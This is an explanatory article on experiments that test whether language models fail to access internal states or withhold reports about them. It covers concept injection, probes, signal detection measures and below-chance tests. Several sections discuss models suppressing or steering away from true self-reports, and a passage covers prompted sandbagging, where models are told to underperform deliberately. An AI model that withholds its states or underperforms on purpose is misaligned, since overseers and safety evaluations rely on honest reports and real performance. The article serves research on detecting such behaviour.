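# Testing whether a language model cannot report an internal state or withholds the report

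## What a language model's internal states and self-reports are

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. When asked about themselves, chat models often answer that they have no feelings, no thoughts and nothing unusual to report. Such answers are hard to check because nobody knows independently what the right answer would be. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) describes a partial solution that Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic devised in 2025, which is to put a known pattern into the network and then ask the model about it.

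In one trial, a researcher tells the model that she can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half of the trials. She then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?" While the model processes the question, she adds a vector for the word "bread" to its activations, the numbers that the network computes as it reads and writes. The model answers no, which is the usual outcome. The wording and the concept "bread" come from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) found that even Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named the injected concept on only about 20% of trials.

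The "no" has three possible explanations. The vector may have been too weak to have much effect on the rest of the computation, in which case there was hardly anything to notice and the answer was roughly correct. The pattern may have persisted, and even influenced the model's wording, but nothing in the network could use it to answer a question about the network's own state. Or the information may have reached the process that formed the answer, but a habit from training, such as disclaiming an inner life, kept it out of the answer. Taken alone, one of Lindsey's transcripts fits either of the last two explanations. With "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting anything and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Lindsey counts this as a failure of introspection, or at least a failure to demonstrate it, since a refusal impulse might have masked whatever the model had registered.

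An *internal state* is a pattern in a model's activations that carries information or affects what the model does. A *self-report* is what the model says about its internal state when someone asks. A model has *self-access* to a state if its computation can use information about the state to form a report, without getting that information from the model's own text. A self-report can be true without self-access, as in Lindsey's example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model because it learned the phrase in training. A *suppressed report* is a case where the information reaches the process that forms the answer, but a disposition, rule or incentive keeps it out of the answer. None of these definitions depends on whether the states are conscious.

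### From tokens to a "no"

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Gemma3-27B, the Google model used in most of the experiments in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, has 62 layers. Within each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token position separately. Both add their output to the vector at each position, and this running sum is called the *residual stream*. A pattern that one layer adds therefore stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

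After the last layer, the output layer converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives the probability that each token comes next. The model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

The "no" in the bread trial is sampled from the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer. An injection might raise the probability of "Yes" from 1% to 20%, and the model would still answer "No" about four times in five. Anyone who reads only the sampled answers will therefore miss much of the injection's effect.

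### How to make and add a steering vector

The vector for "bread" is a *steering vector*: a direction that researchers add to the residual stream to make a concept or state more active. Lindsey's recipe is simple. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread." and record the activations at one layer, on the token just before the reply begins. Do the same for many other words, and subtract their mean:

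*v*(bread) = *a*(bread) − mean of *a*(other words)

The subtraction removes what all the prompts share, such as being requests, and leaves roughly what is particular to bread. A contrasting pair of prompts also works. To get an "all caps" vector, Lindsey subtracted the activations for a control prompt from those for a prompt in capital letters. Either way, the vector captures whatever differs between the prompts, and "thought about bread" is the experimenters' shorthand for the bread vector.

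To inject the vector, the researcher picks a layer and a strength *α*, and replaces the residual stream *h* at that layer with *h* + *αv*. Both choices strongly affect the result. In Opus 4.1 the most effective layer was about two thirds of the way through the network, and in Gemma3-27B the best combination was layer 37 with strength 4. If the strength is too low, the model typically reports nothing. If it is too high, the model stops making sense. Under a strong "vegetables" vector, Lindsey's model responded to the question about injected thoughts with "fruits and vegetables are good for me". *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) also found that coherence fell as strength increased in both models it studied. A denial is therefore weak evidence of anything when the layer or strength is badly chosen.

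The timing of the injection determines what it can directly affect. Lindsey began the injection just before the words "Trial 1" and kept it on throughout the reply, so the vector could affect both the processing of the question and the choice of each word in the reply. In one experiment, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* instead stopped the injection at the last token of the user's turn, so any later effect on the answer had to come through what the network had computed while reading.

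### Reading a state from outside

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a state. For the bread trial, they would record the residual stream on many trials with and without the vector, label the recordings, train the classifier on some of them and test it on the rest. If the classifier succeeds, the state is *decodable*, meaning that an outside classifier can read it. This is a weaker finding than self-access, because the classifier may use information that no later layer of the model uses. If the classifier fails, the state may still be present, since the classifier may be too simple or its training examples badly chosen. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models* (Kaiser and Enderby, 2026) applied three classification methods to denials of sentience by models with 0.6 billion to 120 billion parameters (the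 numbers adjusted during training). The classifiers were meant to detect what a model functionally believes, as opposed to what it outputs. The models consistently denied being sentient, and the classifiers gave no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful. This is evidence against a hidden belief in sentience, but only as far as such classifiers can be trusted on a question whose answer nobody knows.

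The *logit lens* shows which answer an earlier layer favours by applying the model's own output layer to the residual stream there, as if the network ended at that point, so it needs no new classifier. If the middle layers favour "Yes" on a bread trial and the last few favour "No", something late in the network has reversed an emerging answer, which the final output alone would not show. Researchers can also apply the lens to a single direction. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* did so with the average difference between concepts that Gemma3-27B tended to detect and those it tended to miss. The direction favoured tokens such as "facts" and "knowledge" and disfavoured "confused" and "ambiguous". A known weakness of the lens is that training fits the output layer to the last layer's vectors, so the results can be wrong for earlier layers, which may encode the same information in a different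 form.

### How chat models come to refuse and to deny

A language model is trained in stages, and how it talks about itself changes from one stage to the next. In *pretraining*, the network learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues documents and has no settled role as an assistant. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) then trains the model to predict tokens in example dialogues where an assistant answers well.

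The next stage is *preference optimisation*. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the language model to score well on it. Many developers finish with *reinforcement learning* on tasks that a program can check. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the data for this last stage included mathematics problems for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

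Models learn to refuse requests during the later stages of training. For the successor model, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists about 110,000 safety prompts among the 2.15 million in the chat version's fine-tuning data, and about 27,000 among the 260,000 in its preference data. Such data teach a model what to decline. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* hypothesizes that the same training also teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states, which would explain why removing refusal from a model changes its self-reports.

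Researchers can more easily see where denial enters a model when its developer publishes every stage of training. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced denial through the stages of the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in a close stand-in for the pretraining text, and about 2,660 times per billion in the fine-tuning dialogues. Šekrst measured how likely each version of the model was to complete "As an AI language model, I don't have" with "feelings". She also asked the model ten questions about inner life, 25 times each, in a plain question-and-answer form.

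| | Base model | After SFT | After DPO | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "feelings" | 0.0013 | 0.246 | 0.231 | 0.213 |
| Answers asserting an inner life | 30.0% | 25.2% | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| Answers denying one | 41.2% | 44.0% | 61.2% | 58.8% |

The base model gave the word "access" a 96% probability because people ordinarily finish such a sentence that way. Supervised fine-tuning made the vocabulary of denial available, and preference optimisation then halved the remaining assertions. Šekrst points out that every step of this process compares strings of text. No annotator can see the model's internal states, so the training would have produced the same denials whether they were true or false. She grants that this does not rule out internal states contributing to the answers. People also learn from others how to talk about feelings, and what they say can still depend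 on what they feel.

Not all models respond with flat denial. In *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, DeTure (2026) asked 115 models to choose a writing prompt for their own enjoyment, carry it out, and then answer a survey about the texture of their thinking. In both the first and last steps, 84 models had denial rates of 25% or less, while the Qwen 3.5 family denied in 82–95% of cases. Differences in the questions probably partly explain the contrast with the consistent denials Kaiser and Enderby found. DeTure asked about preferences and the texture of thinking, with a preamble that cited research on introspection, and did not ask directly about sentience.

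Post-training, which covers all training after the base model, also adds positive claims to a model's self-reports. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) compared 67 models before and after post-training and found that it increased warm self-descriptions of absorption and meaning in 62 of them. Claims of distress followed a different pattern. In a separate set of chat models, the quarter least willing to claim distress endorsed items about it at 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1 when answering as themselves, and at 0.47 when answering as a typical human. Plisiecki and colleagues interpret this difference as evidence of a gate on first-person claims of distress. It does show that these models can describe distress and withhold those descriptions when answering as themselves. But the models may still have had no distress to report, since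 a model can describe a typical human's distress from its training text alone.

Hedging can also come from training. Anthropic describes its constitution for the Claude models as crucial to their training (*Claude's Constitution*). The constitution acknowledges uncertainty about whether Claude has "some kind of consciousness or moral status" (Fortune, 2026). The online essay *Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?* quotes an Anthropic document on a later model, Claude Mythos, that traces such hedges to training data about this uncertainty.

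Researchers also run small trainings of their own, often with a *low-rank adapter* (LoRA). Ordinary fine-tuning may change every entry of every weight matrix in the network. LoRA keeps the original matrix *W* fixed and trains only an added term, the product *BA* of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with *W* + *BA*. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers, which is 0.4% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. Even a change this small can install a new habit, so an adapter's size does not show that the model could already do before training whatever it can do afterward.

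### Why it matters which kind of "no" it is

Developers and researchers already use self-reports. Plisiecki and colleagues note that they inform safety evaluations and research on the moral status of AI, and Šekrst describes the interviews in which Anthropic records the preferences of models it is about to retire. If a model has no self-access to a state, its denial is not evidence for or against that state. Overseers then have to look with probes and similar tools, and welfare assessors should disregard the denial. If the model is withholding the report, the denial is misleading, and overseers can recover the information by asking or training the model differently. The denial may also cast doubt on the model's other answers. DeTure argues that a model taught to misrepresent its own functional states cannot be trusted to report accurately on anything else, and compares it to an employee trained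 to deny having opinions about the work. The employee in this comparison has opinions and knows what they are, but we would need evidence that either is true of a language model.

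## What "cannot report" and "will not report" each predict

The three explanations for the "no" in the bread trial are too coarse to test. A model cannot report a state that affects nothing, or one that affects its choices but not its answers, yet the two states produce different results in an experiment. A model that needs strong evidence to answer yes also differs from one that identifies the right answer but gives another. Separating these possibilities gives five cases.

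### Five cases behind the same denial

A state is *absent* when the activations carry no information about it at the time of the question, so a model that denies the state is correct. This happens in bread trials without an injection and in trials where later layers cancel a weak vector.

A state is *unused* when the activations carry it but changing it would change neither the model's self-report nor anything else the model does. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) give an example in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, using small networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense with 82% accuracy from the simplest of these networks, the same as from a network trained on mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word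 vectors that the networks started with.

In the *behaviour-only* case, the state changes what the model does, but information about the state does not reach the process that forms the self-report. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, found a likely example. Adding a direction for pain made Qwen2.5-32B delete a user's photographs far more often than adding one for sadness did, but the model never named the pain when Ferrara asked.

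In the *high-threshold* case, the evidence does reach that process and pushes the answer towards yes, but it is rarely strong enough to produce a yes. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes an example in Gemma3-27B. Some components in the later layers, which it calls gates, promote "No" by default. Components in earlier layers respond to an injected vector by suppressing the gates, and the model says yes only if this suppression is strong enough.

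Finally, an answer is *steered away* when the model's computation contains the right answer and a rule selects a different one because the first is right. The clearest examples concern facts rather than internal states. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) gave small chat models multiple-choice questions with ten options and told them to pick the option least likely to be correct. Qwen-2.5-7B then got 2.4% of the economics questions right, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. It could hardly have scored so far below chance without information about which option was right. In the introspective version, a model would register "bread" and for that reason say no or name something else.

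A model lacks access to a state that is unused or that affects its behaviour but not its reports. Suppression means that the model's answer is steered away from the truth. If the state is absent, there is nothing to access or suppress.

The high threshold is a borderline case. It technically fits the definition of a suppressed report, because a reluctance to say yes is a disposition that keeps available information out of the answer. But a high threshold can also serve to prevent false alarms, as in a smoke alarm that ignores burnt toast. The training history of the open model OLMo-3.1-32B supports this second reading. After supervised fine-tuning, the model often claimed to detect injections, but no more often on injected trials than on the others. Preference optimisation brought its false positives close to zero and left a moderate rate of true detections, so the default "No" is part of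 what makes the model's "Yes" informative. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that preference data from any single subject area produced some of this improvement, so it does not depend on training the model to hide its states.

Models can also be reluctant to say yes to questions that are not about themselves. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked open models whether it was wise to use a particular tool in a particular situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. Of the 21 models whose threshold they could determine, 18 said yes less often than the facts warranted. Researchers who interpret a high threshold as suppression of self-reports should therefore show that it is higher for questions about the model's own states than for other yes/no questions of similar difficulty.

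A model can also hold the content of a report while a separate mechanism blocks it. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a vector at one of ten token positions and asked three models to name the position or answer "none". A small set of attention heads (the units that make up a layer's attention) influenced whether the model named any position, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select which one. When the researchers reset the first set of heads to their values from a run without an injection, the models tended to answer "none", even when the later heads still carried the position. Because the researchers caused this blocking themselves, the result shows that it is possible, but not how often it causes ordinary denials.

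### Why a successful probe does not show access

A probe's success does not show that the model is withholding a report, because the probe may pick up information that no later layer uses. Suppose a state adds either +*u* or −*u* to the residual stream, where *u* is some direction, and no later layer has weights that respond to *u*. A probe that measures the component along *u* reads the state perfectly, but the model's output is the same either way. The probe can read the state because its weights are trained to detect *u*, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

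Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what a probe can read in Gemma-2-9B and what the model's answer depends on. They trained their analysis on a probe that reads whether a statement is true, and used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations down into many separate features. They ranked the features by how much weight the probe gave them, and again by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common. Removing shared features flipped the answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

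A model can fail to use information that is present even in its final layer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) found that, in one condition, a probe on the final layer identified the right answer on 74% of the trials where the model had output the wrong candidate answer, 37 times the chance rate. Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that, in vision models that count objects, swapping the activations at some middle-layer positions changed the count, although probes could read little about the count there.

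A better test of whether a model uses information is to remove it and see what changes, as *Amnesic Probing* (2020) does. This still does not show self-access, because the behaviour-only case would also pass. For self-access, the self-report must change with the state while the text stays fixed. Lindsey also requires that the report not be a direct translation of the state into words. A vector for "love" that merely makes the model say "love" would fail this requirement.

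### Separating sensitivity from reluctance

If a model says yes more often after some intervention, it may have become better at detecting the state or just more inclined to say yes in general. Signal detection theory, which comes from research on perception, separates the two. It assumes that each trial produces a random amount of evidence and that the observer says yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold *k*. In the standard version, the evidence on trials without an injection follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On injected trials, the same distribution is shifted up by d′, called the *sensitivity*.

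Let *H* be the hit rate (the detection rate on injected trials) and *F* the false alarm rate, or false positive rate. Let z(*p*) be the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability *p*, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The model says yes whenever the evidence exceeds *k*, which gives z(*F*) = −*k* and z(*H*) = d′ − *k*. Subtracting one from the other gives the sensitivity. Averaging them and reversing the sign gives the *criterion* c, which is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two distributions:

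d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −(z(*H*) + z(*F*))/2 = *k* − d′/2

A positive c means that the model is reluctant to say yes.

The main prediction follows directly. If suppression works as a high threshold, lifting it lowers *k*. Hits and false positives both rise, c falls, and d′ stays roughly where it was, because the evidence has not changed. Teaching the model to detect the state moves the two distributions apart, so d′ rises. Suppose a model starts with 20% hits and 1% false positives:

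| | Hits | False positives | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 1% | 1.48 | 1.58 |
| Threshold one unit lower | 56% | 9% | 1.48 | 0.58 |
| Better detection, same threshold | 56% | 1% | 2.48 | 1.08 |

The hit rate rises from 20% to 56% in both cases, so hits alone don't distinguish them. The criterion c also falls in both, because better detection moves the midpoint from which c is measured. A fall in c therefore shows that suppression was lifted only if d′ stayed the same.

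Dong and colleagues found this pattern in their tool questions, where a fixed rule supplies the right answers. Steering a model, or training it to imitate a steered copy of itself, moved the criterion without significantly changing sensitivity. Training on the right answers raised sensitivity and also moved the criterion. Training can make a model highly sensitive to steering. To check its method, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tested a model trained to report steering and measured a d′ of 5.15 on directions the model had not seen in training, which is equivalent to 99.5% hits with 0.5% false positives.

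The prediction applies only to suppression that acts as a threshold. Suppose instead that a model detects injections with 84% hits and 16% false positives, a d′ of 2, and that a trained habit then changes nine out of ten of its yes answers to no. The observed rates drop to 8.4% and 1.6%, and the measured d′ drops to 0.77. Removing the habit restores d′ to 2, although the model has learned nothing. If the habit changed only the correct yes answers, hits could fall below false positives, making the measured d′ negative. A constant d′ with a falling c is therefore good evidence of a high threshold, but a rising d′ could come either from a new skill or from the end of suppression that acted after the model had in effect decided.

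Rates of exactly 0%, such as Gemma3-27B's false positive rate before refusal ablation, are also a practical problem because z(0) is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the response count and 1 to the number of trials, so the result depends on how many control trials the experimenters ran. No false positives in 100 trials gives z(*F*) = −2.58, and none in 1,000 gives −3.29, so d′ could differ by 0.7 for the same model.

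### When the two distributions differ in spread

The formulas assume equal variance, that is, that the evidence varies as much on injected trials as on the others. This assumption usually fails in human yes/no detection. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* (Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau, 2026) analysed 11 visual detection datasets and found that the standard deviation was on average 1.4 to 1.5 times as large when the target was present. With unequal variance, the measured d′ depends on the threshold. In one of the paper's simulated examples, with a ratio of 1.5, an observer's measured d′ is 1.33 with a strict threshold and 0.67 with a lenient one, although the evidence is the same. Lifting a suppression could therefore look like a loss of sensitivity and hide a real gain.

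Concept injection probably violates the equal-variance assumption too, since some concepts are much easier to detect than others and mixing them spreads out the evidence on injected trials. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) found unequal variance in another task, using the probability a model assigned to its own answer as the evidence that the answer was correct. Variance was unequal in all 42 conditions, and more so in the two chat models than in the base model.

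Researchers can correct for this by measuring hits and false positives at several thresholds and estimating the ratio of the standard deviations, σ, from how the two rates change together. The corrected measure, d_a, is the distance between the means divided by √((1 + σ²)/2), with the standard deviation without a signal set to 1. People provide the extra thresholds through confidence ratings. With a language model, researchers can apply several cut-offs to the difference between the logits for "Yes" and "No". Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, is a poor substitute because it changed both sensitivity and criterion in Cacioli's study.

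### Models that predict their own refusals

Nobody knows the right answer for most internal states, but researchers can check a model's prediction of its own behaviour against what it later does. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) showed four models 300 requests ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, each with two paraphrases, and asked whether they would refuse. Gondil then made each request in a fresh conversation and recorded what the model did. A hit is a predicted refusal that happened, so a negative c here means the model leans towards predicting refusal.

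| Model | d′ | c | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | +0.33 | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | +0.18 | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% |

Llama has the second-highest sensitivity but the lowest accuracy, so accuracy alone would make it look the least self-aware of the four. It was right 98.9% of the time about requests it nearly always refused, but only 68.7% about requests it nearly always answered, because it predicted too many refusals.

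Sensitivity dropped for requests that a model refused only some of the time. For GPT-5.2, d′ was 1.78 on requests it almost always answered and 0.51 on those it refused 20% to 40% of the time. Gondil rightly does not count this as a failure of introspection as such, because even perfect self-knowledge would not predict each outcome if a model refuses a request one time in three. The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. When Gondil counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%.

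A high d′ also does not show where the information came from. Anyone who reads a request for help with a weapon can guess that a chat model will refuse it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that a test of introspection must require privileged access, meaning that the answer must not be predictable from the input alone. Gondil does not compare the model with an outside predictor that sees the same requests, so the study shows how to separate sensitivity from criterion more convincingly than it shows self-access.

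### Scoring worse than chance

Forensic psychologists face a similar problem when a suspect claims not to remember a crime. *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia* (Jelicic, 2018) describes a test they can use, a series of questions about details that only the police and the offender could know, each with two equally plausible answers. Someone with no memory of the crime has to guess and should get about half right. Someone who gets far fewer right has probably recognised the correct answers and avoided them.

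If a person guessed on 100 such questions, the expected score would be 50, with a standard deviation of 5. A score of 35 is three standard deviations below that, and the probability of guessing 35 or fewer correctly is about 0.002. A short test is enough when the person consistently avoids the right answer. *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who seemed to be feigning an intellectual disability. Asked which of two small sets of coins was worth more, he chose wrongly more than ten times in a row. The chance of ten wrong guesses in a row is 1 in 1,024.

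These are probabilities of the score if the person is guessing, which is not the same as the probability that the person is guessing given the score. Jelicic confuses the two in the case of a man who got 14 of 20 questions about a stabbing wrong. Someone who is guessing does at least that badly just under 6% of the time, and Jelicic concludes that the chance that the amnesia was genuine was less than 6%. But if nine out of ten claims of amnesia were genuine, and half of the people feigning it did this badly, about half of the people with such a score would really have amnesia.

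A score at chance is weak evidence for either explanation. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, report that the below-chance criterion detects only 40% to 60% of people who feign, while it classifies about 95% of genuine cases correctly. Nearly half of feigners deliberately mix right and wrong answers to look as if they are guessing.

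A forced choice is useful for testing language models because it leaves out the option of saying no. After an injection, a researcher can ask whether the concept was "bread" or "ocean", and a general reluctance to report anything no longer matters. However, a fixed preference for one label can distort the results. Suppose that every trial injects bread and that the model picks "ocean" 65% of the time whatever happens inside it. It will score 35%, which looks like avoidance but contains no information about the state. Researchers can solve this by injecting ocean on half of the trials. The same preference then produces scores of 35% on bread trials and 65% on ocean trials, or 50% overall, whereas a model that avoids the right answer scores below 50% on both. Researchers should also vary the order and the letters of the options. Ferrara corrects for fixed preferences differently, by comparing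 how strongly the model favours a label with and without an injection.

Such habits can be very strong. In Cacioli's first experiment, none of three small models scored below chance when told to underperform deliberately, and Llama-3-8B mostly shifted towards options E and F. Cacioli (2026) then rotated the options in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*. Under the same instruction, Llama got 72% right when the correct answer was E and 4% when it was A, compared with 38% overall when it was not told to underperform. A researcher who had used only questions with the answer at A would have found what looked like skilled avoidance of the correct answer.

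Yes/no questions have the same weakness, since a model may answer "No" because it is biased against the word "Yes", not because it requires strong evidence. Dong and colleagues tested for this by reversing some questions ("Is using the tool a mistake?") so that "No" favoured acting. In 4 of 16 models, a preference for the word "No" explained nearly all of the apparent caution, while the other 12 were still cautious without it. The binomial calculation also assumes independent trials, but a model's answers to a hundred near-identical prompts may all reflect the same quirk.

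### What each case predicts

The predictions below assume balanced labels, a probe good enough to read the state, and interventions that do what the experimenters intend. "Lifting" means removing the refusal direction or changing the instructions or incentives.

| Case | Probe | Other behaviour | Yes/no question | Lifting | Two-way choice | Brief training to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
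| Absent | Chance | No effect | d′ near 0 | c may fall, d′ stays near 0 | Chance | d′ stays near 0 on new examples |
| Unused | Above chance | No effect | d′ near 0 | c may fall, d′ stays near 0 | Chance | d′ rises only as the model learns a new skill |
| Behaviour only | Above chance | Changes with the state | d′ near 0 | c may fall, d′ stays near 0 | Chance | d′ rises only as the model learns a new skill |
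| High threshold | Above chance | May change | d′ above 0, c high | c falls, d′ roughly unchanged | Above chance | c falls quickly, d′ roughly unchanged |
| Steered away | Above chance | May change | d′ low, zero or negative | d′ rises | Below chance, or at chance if the model mixes its answers | d′ rises after very few examples |

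## Concept injection: planting a state so that the right answer is known

Testing any of these predictions requires trials in which the researcher knows whether the state is present. Nobody knows this for a naturally occurring state, such as unease about a request, so a researcher cannot tell whether a denial is a miss or a correct answer. A report of unease is no easier to score, because a model trained on human writing can produce "I feel uneasy" whether or not it has a corresponding internal state. A probe doesn't solve the problem, because whoever labels its training data would first have to know which examples involve unease.

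Psychologists face the same obstacle with people. As *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* points out, an experimenter cannot set a particular representation in a person's brain and then ask about it, and can only change what the person sees or hears. *Concept injection*, the method used in the bread trial, avoids this obstacle by changing the network's activations while keeping the text the same.

### Lindsey's experiment step by step

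Lindsey made vectors for 50 random words, including "bread", "sadness" and "xylophones", with 100 other words as the baseline. He used the prompt from the bread trial, with a prewritten "Ok." from the model between the explanation and the question. The question also asked what the thought was about. Lindsey ran 50 injected trials for every combination of model, layer and strength (1, 2, 4 or 8), as well as control trials with the same prompt and no vector.

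A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent and claimed to notice an injected thought before or while naming the right concept or a closely related one. The order matters because a model that has already written the word can infer from its own text that something is odd. Under Lindsey's rule, one late-layer trial failed because the model denied detecting anything, described its state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then announced an injected thought about amphitheaters.

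Sonnet 4 had to mark answers as incoherent if they denied having thoughts or the ability to introspect. This is a drawback for studying withheld reports, because "I notice nothing unusual" and "As an AI, I have no thoughts" both count as failures, although the second sounds much more like a trained disclaimer.

Scored this way, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and none of the released Claude models gave a false positive in 100 control trials. These samples are small: ten successes in 50 trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 11% to 33%, and zero false positives in 100 trials are compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%. Picking the best of many settings also tends to inflate the result, though probably not by much here, since a reworded prompt gave 18%. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a study of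 models that process images as well as text, measured this effect by choosing its settings on 50 concepts and testing them on 100 others. The success rate fell from 38% to 33%.

In Opus 4.1, success peaked sharply at one layer, and injections in later layers sometimes made the model mention the concept without recognising it as an injected thought. Injection strengths 2 and 4 worked about equally well. But the model missed some concepts at strengths that were enough for others, so a weak injection does not explain every denial.

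Strength values are not comparable across papers. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* multiplies the raw concept vector, whose average length in Gemma3-27B is 4,664, so strength 4 adds a vector about 18,700 long. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) scales each vector to length 1, so strength 4 would add a vector of length 4. Zou and colleagues set the strength relative to the length of the activation they are changing. A replication that uses the same strength value but a different scaling method may be a very different experiment.

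### Four criteria for a report to count as introspection

Lindsey's scoring follows from four criteria. *Accuracy* means the description of the state is true. *Grounding* means the description depends causally on the state, so it would change if the state changed. *Internality* means the state's influence on the description does not pass through text the model has already written. *Metacognitive representation* means the model represents that it is in the state and does not just turn the state into words.

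Requiring the model to name the right concept tests accuracy. Comparing injected trials with controls tests grounding, since only the vector differs, and the rule about order tests internality. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiment does not directly demonstrate metacognitive representation, but it does provide indirect evidence. An urge to say "bread" is not enough to answer whether anything unusual is going on, so a model that says yes must have computed something further about its state. Self-access, as defined earlier, requires grounding and internality but not metacognitive representation.

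### Separating the name from the "yes"

Lindsey's 20% is not a hit rate in the sense of signal detection theory, because a trial fails if the model says yes and then names the wrong concept. A low score could come from reluctance to say yes or from trouble finding the word. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* therefore reports four rates:

| Rate | Trials | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Injected | The model claims to notice something |
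| False positive rate | Not injected | The model claims to notice something |
| Introspection rate | Injected | The model claims to notice something and names the concept |
| Forced identification rate | Injected, with the answer begun for the model | The model names the concept |

In forced identification, the researchers begin the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and have the model continue from there. Any reluctance to claim detection no longer matters, because the claim is already written.

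In an experiment on Gemma3-27B, researchers reset the strongest gates, which are late components that promote "No" by default, to the values they have without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, but forced identification fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%. The model had largely stopped saying yes, but it still had the information needed to name the concept on most of the trials where it had it before.

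High forced identification with low detection does not establish that the model is withholding a report, because it fits both a high threshold for reporting and a state that affects only behaviour. An injected "bread" vector makes the word "bread" more likely, so the model may complete the prewritten words "The thought is about" with "bread" even if it has no self-access to the injection. When *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* stopped the injection before the answer began, detection barely changed, but mentions of the right concept dropped sharply for injections in the middle and later layers. Much of the naming had apparently come from the vector acting on the answer as the model wrote it. Stopping the injection before the prewritten words would make the forced identification test more informative.

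### Replications and failures in open-weight models

The basic effect also appears in models other than Claude. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* tested 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. At their best layers, Qwen3-235B claimed to detect an injection on 53.9% of trials and Llama 3.1 405B on 31.7%. The rate of correct naming never exceeded 14% in either model. Neither gave a false positive, but there were only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so the true false-positive rates could still be several percent. The percentages exclude incoherent answers, which were common at some settings. At many layers, the injected Qwen was about as likely to say that a *different* model had been injected, so not every yes is evidence that a model can access its own state.

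Gemma3-27B detected injections on 38.2% of trials on average, but the rate varied widely between concepts. With 100 trials for each of 500 concepts, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found 55 that the model detected at least 90% of the time and 63 that it never detected. The model always detected "garlic" and never detected "irony" or "silk". Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", so a concept that one model misses may be easy for another to detect.

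Zou and colleagues' position-naming task needs neither a judge nor the word "yes", because the researchers read the answer from the first token's logits. Averaged over six ways of labelling the ten positions, the three models named the right position on 44% to 66% of injected trials, against 10% for guessing. These figures come from concepts that had done well in calibration. The "none" answers were less stable across labellings. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "none" on 97% of uninjected trials when the labels were letters in order, but on only 13% when they were shuffled digits.

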